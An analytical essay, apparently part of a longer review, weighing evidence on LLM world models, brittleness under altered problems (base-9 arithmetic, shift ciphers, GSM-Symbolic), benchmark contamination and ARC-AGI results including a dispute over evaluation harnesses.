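Some developers now train language models to be simulators instead of waiting for a simulator to emerge. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes two models from the Chinese company Alibaba that predict what an environment will return, given the history of an interaction and an agent's latest action. They cover seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web browsers, Android phones and software projects, all represented as text. For a phone, the model receives a written description of the elements on the screen and produces a similar description of the next screen.

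Training used more than 10 million records of actions and their results. The model first continued next-token training on these records, then trained on examples of reasoning about the next state before predicting it, and finally received rewards for accurate predictions. In one of the Qwen Team's examples, an agent runs a Python script, and the model predicts from the array sizes that the program will run out of memory and writes the error message. A user can also set conditions, for example by asking the model to simulate a computer with two gigabytes of free disk space, on which a large download finishes but the installation then fails.

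The Qwen Team report that their models predict these environments better than leading general models, judged against real interactions. They also found that training agents in the simulated environments could produce larger gains than training in real ones alone, partly because they could deliberately make the simulation awkward. Models first trained to predict environments also performed better as agents on seven benchmarks. These are a developer's claims about its own product, and much of the scoring relied on written criteria for judging open-ended output, which may reward plausible predictions as well as correct ones. The gains in agents' performance are better evidence, because agents would be unlikely to learn transferable skills from a badly inaccurate simulator.

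The project answers part of Pearl's objection, since the training data consist of actions and their consequences. It does less to answer LeCun's. Everything in a terminal is text, so the model's input can contain nearly everything relevant, and none of the seven environments includes the continuous physical world.

### Which meanings the evidence supports

The case for a decodable state is strong. In Othello models, experiments that changed the state produced the predicted effect, and several teams have confirmed the finding. In general LLMs, the evidence covers simpler relations such as "left of" and "above", and the tests of whether the model uses the state are weaker. The claim that LLMs represent nothing beyond word patterns is mistaken.

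Language models can also simulate environments, at least those that text describes well and for which developers have many records of actions and results. Their reliability in unfamiliar situations is much less certain. The Manhattan networks gave excellent directions until something unexpected happened, but training on more varied routes largely fixed this without a change of architecture. Critics who rely on those results have found a weakness in some training data, which may or may not be a limit of the method.

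The claim that next-token training by itself yields a causal model has little support. LLMs can repeat and apply causal knowledge that people have written down, but the orbit network had to find the mechanism itself and failed, even though its predictions were nearly perfect. This result shows that accurate prediction does not guarantee a causal model. Because it comes from one small network trained only on positions, it does not show that a language model can never acquire one.

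These experiments provide almost no evidence about whether language models have physical common sense, because none of them tests whether a model can predict how objects will move, bend or break. LeCun's byte count does not show that text and images are insufficient for learning to do this. His point about household robots is better evidence that something is missing, though a robot may also fail because it lacks good hands or fast control.

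## Why answers change when only the surface of a problem changes

The Manhattan networks gave nearly perfect directions until a forced turn took them off the expected route. Gary Marcus has argued since the late 1990s that neural networks in general have this weakness. In his view they interpolate, meaning that they handle new cases that fall among their training examples but fail to extend a rule to cases outside that range. If he is right, LLMs should show *brittleness*, which is failure when a problem changes in a way that should not affect its difficulty. A model might add correctly in base 10 but not in base 9, or solve puzzles about the ordinary alphabet but not about a reordered one. In 2023 and 2024 several research groups found failures of this kind, some of them very large. Later tests showed that some of these failures had almost disappeared in the first reasoning models.

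### Copying a binary number

Marcus's simplest example is the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns whatever it receives. *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2003), describes a small network that he trained to copy four-digit binary numbers. He showed it only even numbers, which end in 0, such as 1010 and 0100, and then gave it 1111. People who see such examples answer 1111, but the network generally answered 1110.

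The cause lies in how the network learns. It has an input node and an output node for each digit. In the simplest version, a weighted connection runs from every input to every output. After each example, backpropagation, the standard training method, changes the weight from input i to output j by:

Δwⱼᵢ = η · δⱼ · xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the input digit, δⱼ is the error signal at output j, and η sets the size of the step. The last input digit is 0 in every training example, so the weights from that node never change from their random starting values. The last output's target is also always 0, so it learns to produce 0 every time. Success with the first three digits doesn't help, because each output's error signal depends only on its own target. Marcus calls this *training independence* and argues that extra layers between input and output do not remove it.

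He accepts that 1110 is a legitimate inference, since the last digit is never 1 in the training data. But he argues that people make a different inference, and that they do so very early in life. He and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of invented sentences with either an ABA pattern, such as "ga na ga", or an ABB pattern. The infants then heard sentences made entirely of new words, and they paid more attention to those that broke the familiar pattern.

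Marcus writes that it is simply incorrect to say that such networks cannot represent rules. A network that stores an entire number in a single node can copy any number, and one with a node for each digit can do so if somebody sets its weights correctly. His narrower claim is that backpropagation will not find those weights when the network is trained only on even numbers.

Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers solved the problem with a standard kind of neural network in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021). They trained networks to copy the 16 even five-digit binary numbers and tested them on the 16 odd ones. An ordinary network in which every input connects to every output copied 12% of the odd numbers correctly, averaged over 100 runs. A convolutional network copied 100%. It applies the same small set of weights at every position, so whatever it learned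 about copying the first digit also applied to the last. Mitchell and Bowers used the same idea to solve the ABA and ABB task.

Marcus can reply that the designers supplied part of the rule by building in the assumption that all digits should be treated the same way. He had already raised this possibility in the book, where he asked whether a future learning method that solved the problem would be an alternative to symbolic rules or only a way of implementing them. If the designers did supply part of the rule, a network's success does not refute him, but it does mean that his claim depends on a network's architecture and does not apply to neural networks in general.

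An LLM differs from Marcus's network in two relevant ways. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, as a convolutional network does, and it represents each token by a long list of numbers (a distributed representation) instead of a separate node. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) reports that networks with a separate node for each symbol could not extend an identity rule beyond their training set, while networks with distributed representations partly could. The proof from training independence therefore does not carry over to LLMs. Marcus concluded more broadly in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that deep learning must be combined with other techniques to reach AGI. For LLMs, that conclusion needs support from experiments.

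### Arithmetic in base 9

In most of these experiments, the researcher picks a task that the model does well, changes a detail that doesn't affect the required reasoning, and compares accuracy before and after. The detail may be a name, a number, the order of the alphabet or an extra, irrelevant clause. A model that has learned a general procedure should do about equally well on both versions. If its accuracy falls, it has probably learned something tied to the usual version, provided that the altered problem is no harder and the model has understood the instructions. Kambhampati's renamed planning problems follow this design, whereas Chollet's ARC tasks are meant to be entirely new.

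Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, applied this design to 11 tasks, which they called counterfactual because each changes a condition that people normally take for granted. In base 9, for example, the digits run from 0 to 8, and "10" means nine. To add 58 and 36, one adds 8 and 6 to get fourteen, which is 15 in base 9, writes 5 and carries 1. Then 5 + 3 + 1 is nine, or 10 in base 9, so the answer is 105. Children learn the same procedure in base 10, where the answer is 94.

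To find out whether a model had understood the new condition, Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check. For arithmetic, they asked for the next whole number after a given one, which requires knowing that in base 9 the number after 8 is 10. These are the results for GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, when they told it to reason step by step:

| Task | Usual condition | Altered condition | Accuracy, usual | Accuracy, altered | Comprehension check, altered |
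|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Work out a program's result | Lists count from 0 | Lists count from 1 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises mostly fit common sense | Premises violate common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Normal starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | 88% | 54% | 100% |
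| Locate objects from compass directions | Normal axes | Axes rotated by 180° | 98% | 9% | 100% |

GPT-4's accuracy at judging legality fell almost to the 50% that guessing would score on the chess task, even though it could say where the knights and bishops now stood.

The models' accuracy seems to depend more on how common a condition is than on how close it is to the usual one. GPT-4 scored 74% in base 16 and 60% in base 8, which programmers use, but 57% in base 11 and 39% in base 9, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. One would expect this pattern if the models had learned separate procedures from separate bodies of text.

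Yet GPT-4's results are also evidence of a general skill. Models that did better on the usual version of a task mostly did better on the altered version too. When Wu and colleagues put 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 39% to 88%. The examples did not change its weights, so the model already had most of the ability it needed. Its accuracy levelled off below the 99.9% it scored in base 10 with the same number of examples. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum and that a model can do both at once.

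They also concede that some altered tasks may have been harder. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than sums in base 10. Another task was to name a particular note of a well-known melody in an unusual key. A musician might recall the note in the original key and then transpose it, which adds a step. Such extra work could explain some of the fall in accuracy, but it is unlikely to explain a drop from 98% to 39% on two-digit addition.

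Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they suppose that people might also do worse under unfamiliar conditions when short of time, and would succeed given enough time to think and revise. This is plausible for arithmetic in base 9, but less so for logic. In a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, people must decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. Most fail when the rule concerns letters and numbers, but succeed when a rule of the same form concerns under-age drinking. People also tend to accept a bad argument when they believe its conclusion. GPT-4's fall in accuracy from 99% to 83% on premises that violate common sense looks like a human failing, so it cannot by itself distinguish LLMs from people. Marcus himself cites an experiment in which people learned to compensate for a distortion in a computer mouse's movement at one or two points on the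 screen, and compensated less the farther they moved from those points.

### Common ciphers and probable sentences

The failures in base 9 raise the question of why rarity should matter at all for a task with one correct answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, traced it to the training objective. Autoregression is another name for predicting the next token from those before it. A system trained to do this learns which texts are probable, and McCoy and colleagues predicted that this knowledge would influence its answers even where probability is irrelevant. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the prediction as the product of a Bayesian analysis. In outline, a system that decodes a message has to weigh how well each candidate fits the input against how probable the candidate was to begin with:

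P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) · P(answer)

If the system could decode perfectly, the first factor would be 0 for every wrong answer and the second would make no difference. Suppose instead that its decoding favours the right answer over a wrong one by only 20 to 1. If the wrong answer is 1,000 times as probable a sentence as the right one, the system will favour the wrong answer by 50 to 1.

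Shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, are a convenient test. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". All 25 possible shifts are equally easy for anyone who knows the method, but people rarely write about most of them. Shifts of 1 and 3 appear in explanations of ciphers, and internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least 50% with a shift of 13, but only 2% with a shift of 2 and below 3% with each of the remaining shifts. When it failed, it often produced fluent English with no connection to the message. For example, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

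Other tasks showed the same pattern. When GPT-4 formed acronyms from lists of words, it got 76% right using the first letters and 3% using the second letters. Poor spelling does not explain this, since it spelled 99.9% of words correctly in a separate test. GPT-4 also did better when the answer was more probable. It reversed 97% of word lists correctly when the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% when it was an improbable string of words. On the cipher with a shift of 13, it got 51% right when the answer was probable and 13% when it was improbable.

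The following year OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and the same researchers tested it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that it formed 100% of first-letter acronyms and 99.9% of second-letter ones correctly. On all five tasks that had a common and a rare version, it scored about equally well on both. The difference reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder. If every word in a list began with "i", for instance, the model sorted the list into alphabetical order much more reliably than into reverse order. For some of the rare tasks, including the second-letter acronyms, it also wrote far more intermediate text than for the common versions.

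The effect of answer probability was more persistent. On the cipher, o1-preview scored 92% when the answer was most probable and 47% when it was least probable. Both scores are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is wider, at 45 percentage points compared with 38. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the written-out reasoning has the same bias because it is also generated text. They propose giving the model a component that involves no probabilities, such as the ability to run Python programs. A short program can decode any shift cipher without error, and current harnesses usually let the model run one. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the scaling-only claim than against the extended claim, though an LLM with tools must still decide when to use them.

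### Shuffled alphabets

Melanie Mitchell's work on analogy responded to a report by Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, that GPT-3 matched or beat their students on several kinds of analogy problem. One kind uses strings of letters. If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to? Most people answer *ijkm*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

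Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, first repeated the experiment and obtained similar results for GPT-3. They then changed the alphabet, either by reordering 2, 5, 10 or 20 of its letters or by replacing the letters with symbols. If *e* and *m* trade places, for example, *abcd* changes to *abcm*, and *ijkl* should change to *ijke*. Each problem given to the models included the full new alphabet. When asked which letter came before or after another in the new alphabet, the models generally answered correctly.

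Unlike Wu and colleagues, they also tested 263 people, recruited online, on the altered problems. On simple problems, people stayed accurate while the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. On complex problems, which combined several changes at once, people and models both did poorly with any alphabet. A second test used grids of digits with one entry missing. Moving the gap from the bottom right corner to another position made no difference to people but sharply reduced the models' accuracy. Replacing the digits with symbols had little effect on people or models, so an unfamiliar surface does not always lower accuracy.

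The human results answer the objection that altered problems are simply harder. If a shuffled alphabet made the simple problems much harder in general, people's accuracy should have fallen too. But a change can be harder for a language model than for a person for reasons unrelated to analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) used this point in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* to defend their original claim, which *Response* (2023) had also challenged with modified letter strings. They argue that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count along an unfamiliar sequence, and LLMs are known to count badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it solved the altered problems at roughly the human level.

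Webb and colleagues have a good case if the aim is to isolate the ability to see an analogy, since the program did the counting and GPT-4 still had to find the relation. Lewis and Mitchell can answer that people needed no such help, and that a robust reasoner would not need a tool to count to three. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately used simple prompts and no reasoning models, so their study does not show how a model that writes out its steps would perform.

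### Five small kiwis

School mathematics is closer to the work that people want from LLMs. GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 word problems that require only basic arithmetic, was a standard test for years, and by 2024 leading models answered about 95% correctly. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study mostly by researchers at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. The team filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same test, then tried them on 25 models.

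The researchers also made the problems longer. They might add another price change, and then a discount, to a question about the price of a phone call. These additions require more calculation, so they change more than the surface of the problem. Their last change was to add a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

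| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 81% | 38% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79% | 42% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data. The evidence for this varies greatly from column to column. New names and numbers made little difference to the strongest models, and chance could account for much of the change. On 100 questions, the measured score of a model whose true accuracy is 95% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov reanalysed the data and found that the falls in accuracy were not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and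 colleagues accept that this follows from their critics' assumptions but reject those assumptions. In their view, someone who understands a question will answer it correctly every time, whatever the names, so any variation is a sign of poor understanding. They point out that 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on the altered ones. This suggests a real effect, but all 25 models answered the same 100 original questions, and if those happened to contain slightly easier numbers, most of the models would do worse on the altered versions.

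Noise can't explain the last column, because the irrelevant clause lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points compared with new names and numbers alone, while scores across versions of the test had a standard deviation of less than five. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question, without the extra clause, generally didn't restore their accuracy. But some of the questions were ambiguous. In one, people buy ten loaves and ten muffins and plan to donate a few of them, and the question asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins. The intended answer ignores the donation, but many readers would assume it was mentioned for a reason and subtract the donated items, as o1-preview did. Pupils also learn to use every number in a problem, because school problems seldom contain useless ones, and Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't give the test to people. Ambiguity doesn't explain the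 errors on the kiwi question, or on one where o1-preview applied last year's lower prices to a purchase that the question explicitly placed in the present.

### Questions the model has already seen

A fall in accuracy may also mean that the first score was too high. GSM8K has been on the internet since 2021, and its questions may have entered the training data of later models. Researchers call this *contamination*. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a fraction c of the original questions and can solve any question of that type with probability a. Its expected accuracy on the originals is then:

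c + (1 − c) · a

Suppose a model has memorised a fraction c of the original questions and can solve a fraction a of any such questions without relying on memory. Memorised answers don't help on altered questions, so its accuracy there is a, and the fall from its original score is c · (1 − a). Gemma 2 9B's scores of 87% and 79% would fit a model that had memorised about 38% of the originals and could solve 79% of any such questions. Changing the names would not have confused this model. Its skill would be general but only moderately reliable, and memorisation would have inflated its score on the original test. Mirzadeh and colleagues themselves offer contamination as one explanation for the falls.

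Other comparisons help distinguish brittleness from contamination. The questions with new numbers and those with an irrelevant clause were both newly generated, so memorised answers cannot explain the difference in results. A model that had memorised the original solution would have ignored the kiwis' size. Memory of the hidden sentences also cannot explain the contrast between ciphers with shifts of 1 and 2, because both used the same sentences. McCoy and colleagues' comparison of probable and improbable sentences is weaker evidence of brittleness. They took the probable sentences from a news site, which may have been in GPT-4's training data, and made the improbable ones by substituting and shuffling words. Some of the apparent preference for probable text could therefore be memory of particular sentences.

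In later models, contamination can hide brittleness as well as produce results that look like it. The GSM-Symbolic templates are public, and the kiwi problem became well known. A model that answers 190 may have learned to disregard irrelevant clauses, or it may have learned this particular problem. Training that rewards correct answers to mathematics problems can teach the general skill, but a model could also score high on the published questions because it had seen them in training. A convincing repeat of the test would need new alterations that nobody had published before the model's training ended.

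### How much brittleness is left

By late 2024, reasoning models were much less brittle than the models in the first studies. Accuracy on second-letter acronyms rose from 3% with GPT-4 to 99.9% with o1-preview. Two additional clauses lowered GPT-4o's score by about seven points but barely changed o1-preview's. Some of the remaining weakness now appeared on harder problems instead, as in the sorting task. The irrelevant clause still lowered o1-preview's score by 15 points, about half of GPT-4o's drop, and improbable answers reduced its accuracy as much as they had reduced GPT-4's.

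None of these studies tested a model newer than o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. They are poor evidence about the systems of 2026, which have had much more reward training and routinely run code. The 2023 figures for base 9 and ciphers are too old to establish a present limitation. Given the trend from GPT-4 to o1-preview, the simplest of these failures have probably shrunk further, but the trend doesn't show whether the preference for probable answers has gone.

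Marcus's original argument applies only loosely to LLMs. His network got the last digit wrong because nothing in its training could change the relevant weights, whereas GPT-4 could already do some arithmetic in base 9 and improved greatly after 16 examples. The evidence better supports a weaker claim: on tasks where an LLM makes mistakes at all, it tends to make more of them as the task or the correct answer becomes rarer in its training text. Better training has raised the difficulty at which this starts to show, and no experiment has identified a limit to this improvement.

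The weaker claim matters more under some definitions of AGI than others. Most paid desk work consists of tasks that many people have already done and written about, so a system could do it well despite a bias towards the familiar. The bias is more serious under Hassabis's standard, which requires the highest levels of scientific creativity, because a new theory is improbable text until somebody has written it.

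## Tasks designed to be new to the model

While the experiments on brittleness altered familiar problems, François Chollet designed puzzles unlike anything a system has practised on, because he regards success at familiar tasks as weak evidence of intelligence. He called them the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI). For five years they were among the best evidence that LLMs could not cope with novelty. Reasoning models then caught up, and by September 2026 one model had a nearly perfect score on a third version of the test, released six months earlier.

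### How developers can buy skill

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes having a skill from acquiring one efficiently. If a person plays chess well, we can infer that the person is intelligent, because they had to learn the game using an ability they could have applied to learning other things. We can't infer the same of a chess program, because its developers can "buy" skill, as Chollet puts it, with unlimited prior knowledge or training data. He concludes that no skill demonstrates a machine's intelligence except the skill of learning a wide range of new tasks.

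His measure, in simplified form, is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × GD / (P + E)]

The last three terms are fractions of the shortest program that solves the task. P, for priors, is the fraction that the system's initial state supplies. E, for experience, is the fraction that new and relevant information could have supplied during learning. GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the fraction still missing given both the initial state and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. The full formula also averages over the system's possible courses of training.

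Suppose the shortest solution to a puzzle is 1,000 bits long. One system starts with 100 of those bits, gets 400 from a few examples, and must generalise to cover the other 500. Its generalisation difficulty (GD) is 0.5. Dividing that by the share it started with plus the share it got from examples gives a ratio of 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 1. A second system has practised on a million similar puzzles and starts with 950 bits. Its GD is at most 0.05, so its ratio is at most about 0.05. Both systems solve the puzzle, but the first system's result counts for about 20 times as much.

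Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure of intelligence for a real LLM, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task and developers rarely publish their training data. Chollet offers his definition as a practical guide and says that others may be equally valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it.

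ARC tries to limit prior knowledge and experience instead of calculating them. Each puzzle comes with only a few examples, which limits experience. The puzzles require only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, assumptions that people seem to be born with, such as that objects persist, that agents pursue goals and that small numbers can be compared. Chollet said that nobody should use such a test on systems with more prior knowledge than the test assumes, a condition that later became important.

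### A puzzle worked through

The puzzle below has the same rule as an ARC-AGI-1 task described in *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026). The digits stand for colours (0 is black, 2 red, 3 green, 4 yellow and 5 grey), and a slash marks the end of a row.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0 0 5 / 0 5 0 / 5 0 0 | 3 3 3 / 4 4 4 / 2 2 2 |
| Example 2 | 0 5 0 / 0 0 5 / 0 5 0 | 4 4 4 / 3 3 3 / 4 4 4 |
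| Test | 0 0 5 / 5 0 0 / 0 5 0 | ? |

In both examples, a row turns red if its grey square is on the left, yellow if it is in the middle and green if it is on the right. The answer is therefore 3 3 3 / 2 2 2 / 4 4 4. Example 1 alone would also fit a rule that turns the top row green, the middle row yellow and the bottom row red, but the top row in Example 2 turns yellow.

A solver could reach the same answer by reading each row as a number and noting that 005 gives 3, 050 gives 4 and 500 gives 2. That rule does not use position and would not work on a grid four squares wide. ARC's scoring checks only the output grid, so both solvers would get the same score.

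### From grids to games

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 both consist of puzzles like this one, on grids of up to 30 × 30 squares. Those in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, require more reasoning steps. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that people need about 30 seconds for a task from the first version and 300 seconds for one from the second. The foundation had more than 400 untrained people try the second set to make sure every task was solvable. However, people averaged only 64% on a public set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, a figure that Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) cite in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*.

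ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. The games have no instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones.

The score depends on the number of actions an agent takes. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking does not lower it. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is (h/a)², with a small bonus for beating the baseline. An agent that finishes every level in twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. One that needs ten times as many would score 1%, but in practice the foundation stops an agent after five times the human number.

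The foundation writes that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them completed every level the first time they encountered the game. Someone therefore finished each game in the set, but this does not mean that a typical person can finish all of them.

### What happened to the scores

These results show how AI systems have progressed on all three versions. The ARC-AGI-3 results come from the foundation's own minimal software, which it now calls the Standard harness.

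| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner, using program search | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best competition entry | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | Preview of OpenAI's o3 | 76% (low effort), 88% (high effort) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner | 24% |
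| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Between 2019 and 2024, LLMs grew enormously and their scores on tests of knowledge rose sharply, but their scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely changed. This plateau supports the critics' case against scaling alone. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026 even the latest models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they could not reason before answering. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that models with scores above 90% in many MMLU categories got less than 20% on ARC-AGI-2.

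ARC scores rose with reasoning models. Chollet, as quoted by Beger and colleagues, called o3's result "a genuine breakthrough" and described a qualitative change from the earlier limits of LLMs. Marcus objected that OpenAI had trained the model on ARC's public training tasks, whereas people solve the puzzles without such preparation.

By March 2026 the foundation's position was that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, but only in subjects that the underlying model knows well and where answers can be checked exactly. *ARC-AGI-3* says that human reasoning is not bound by domain knowledge in this way. That overstates the difference, since people's success on Wason's card puzzle also depends on its subject matter. When the paper was written, no leading model scored above 1% on the new games, but that changed within months. Alberto, in *OpenAI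 GPT-5.6*, reports a rise from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 to 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and then 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. He found the last score scandalously bad compared with people's and scandalously good compared with other models'.

### The harness dispute

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results from the same day, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model selects what to write in its visible notes, and its private reasoning is lost after each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to keep the reasoning from one request to the next and to compress older material when the record grows too long.

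| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

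Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting with the Provider Adapter, but between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness. Much of what the Standard harness measured in Astra was therefore how well it kept notes. The people who set the human baseline kept their memories between moves, so the Provider Adapter is closer to their situation. The Standard harness has the advantage of testing every company's model under the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to win under them.

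OpenAI had complained about this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, compared with 7.8% on the official leaderboard. That is almost five times as high, but OpenAI claimed a tripling, so the two scores may come from different sets of games. Chollet replied, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that harnesses built for the benchmark are not allowed, but general settings that any customer can use are fair if the company reports them and their cost.

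An earlier experiment shows why he draws the line there. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around a few public games. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game with the harness and 0% without it. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness, because the strategy that people had put into it did not transfer. The Provider Adapter contains no such strategy, so it cannot explain Astra's result in the same way.

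Comparisons across harnesses are still misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that widely shared reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The like-for-like rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%. For the extended claim, 99.9% is the more relevant number, because it describes a system customers can use. Both Astra figures were still current on 28 October, when EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reported them.

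The number of actions is more directly relevant to Chollet's definition. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Within a game, it needed less experience than people did to learn the skill. ARC Prize concedes that it had thought an AI might finish the games but would need far more exploration than people. Instead, once a leading model has worked out the mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

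### Whether the tests or the claims changed

The foundation replaced its test twice in about a year, and each new version contained something that current models did badly. It was open about this, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target that requires new versions of the test. The foundation's definition of AGI, a system that can acquire any skill a human can as efficiently as a human can, has stayed much the same since 2019.

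The scoring of ARC-AGI-3 also changed shortly after release, with little effect. The baseline at launch was the second-best of ten human players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The April revision of the paper uses an easier baseline, a player nearer the middle of those who finished the level. Opus 4.6's score went from 0.25% to 0.50% and GPT-5.4's from 0.26% to 0.20%, so the revision cannot account for the later rise.

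The claims about LLMs narrowed more than the definition did. Chollet first held that LLMs only retrieve and recombine familiar patterns, then limited this claim to models that do not reason before answering. The later claim, that reasoning models are confined to subjects they know well, is hard to reconcile with success at unfamiliar games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had said that the games would require new capabilities, including exploration, planning, memory and working out a goal. If so, a system built around an LLM now has those capabilities, at least in small games.

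In a statement OpenAI published with Astra, ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt said the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize declines to call it AGI because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and definite goals. It notes that it said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. This may be a fair account of what remains to be achieved, but it means that no ARC score so far could have established AGI, while low scores served for years as evidence against the LLM route. Those who relied on the low scores should accept high scores as evidence for that route.

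### Right answers from the wrong rule

Melanie Mitchell's group has looked for the difference between solving the grey-square puzzle by position and solving it by the digits. The group uses ConceptARC, a set of 480 easy test items organised around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", introduced in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found GPT-4 far behind people on these items.

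Two years later that gap in accuracy had closed. Beger and colleagues gave o3 the grids as text, and it got 77% right at medium effort, compared with 73% for people, who saw pictures. They also asked for the rule behind each answer and sorted the rules by hand into those that matched the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that were wrong. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

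In one task, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the numerical code of their colour, and deleting the first two. The codes are arbitrary labels, so the rule fitted the examples by accident and gave a wrong answer on the test grid. In another task, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 took the colour codes that appeared least often, sorted them and returned the second smallest, which happened to be correct.

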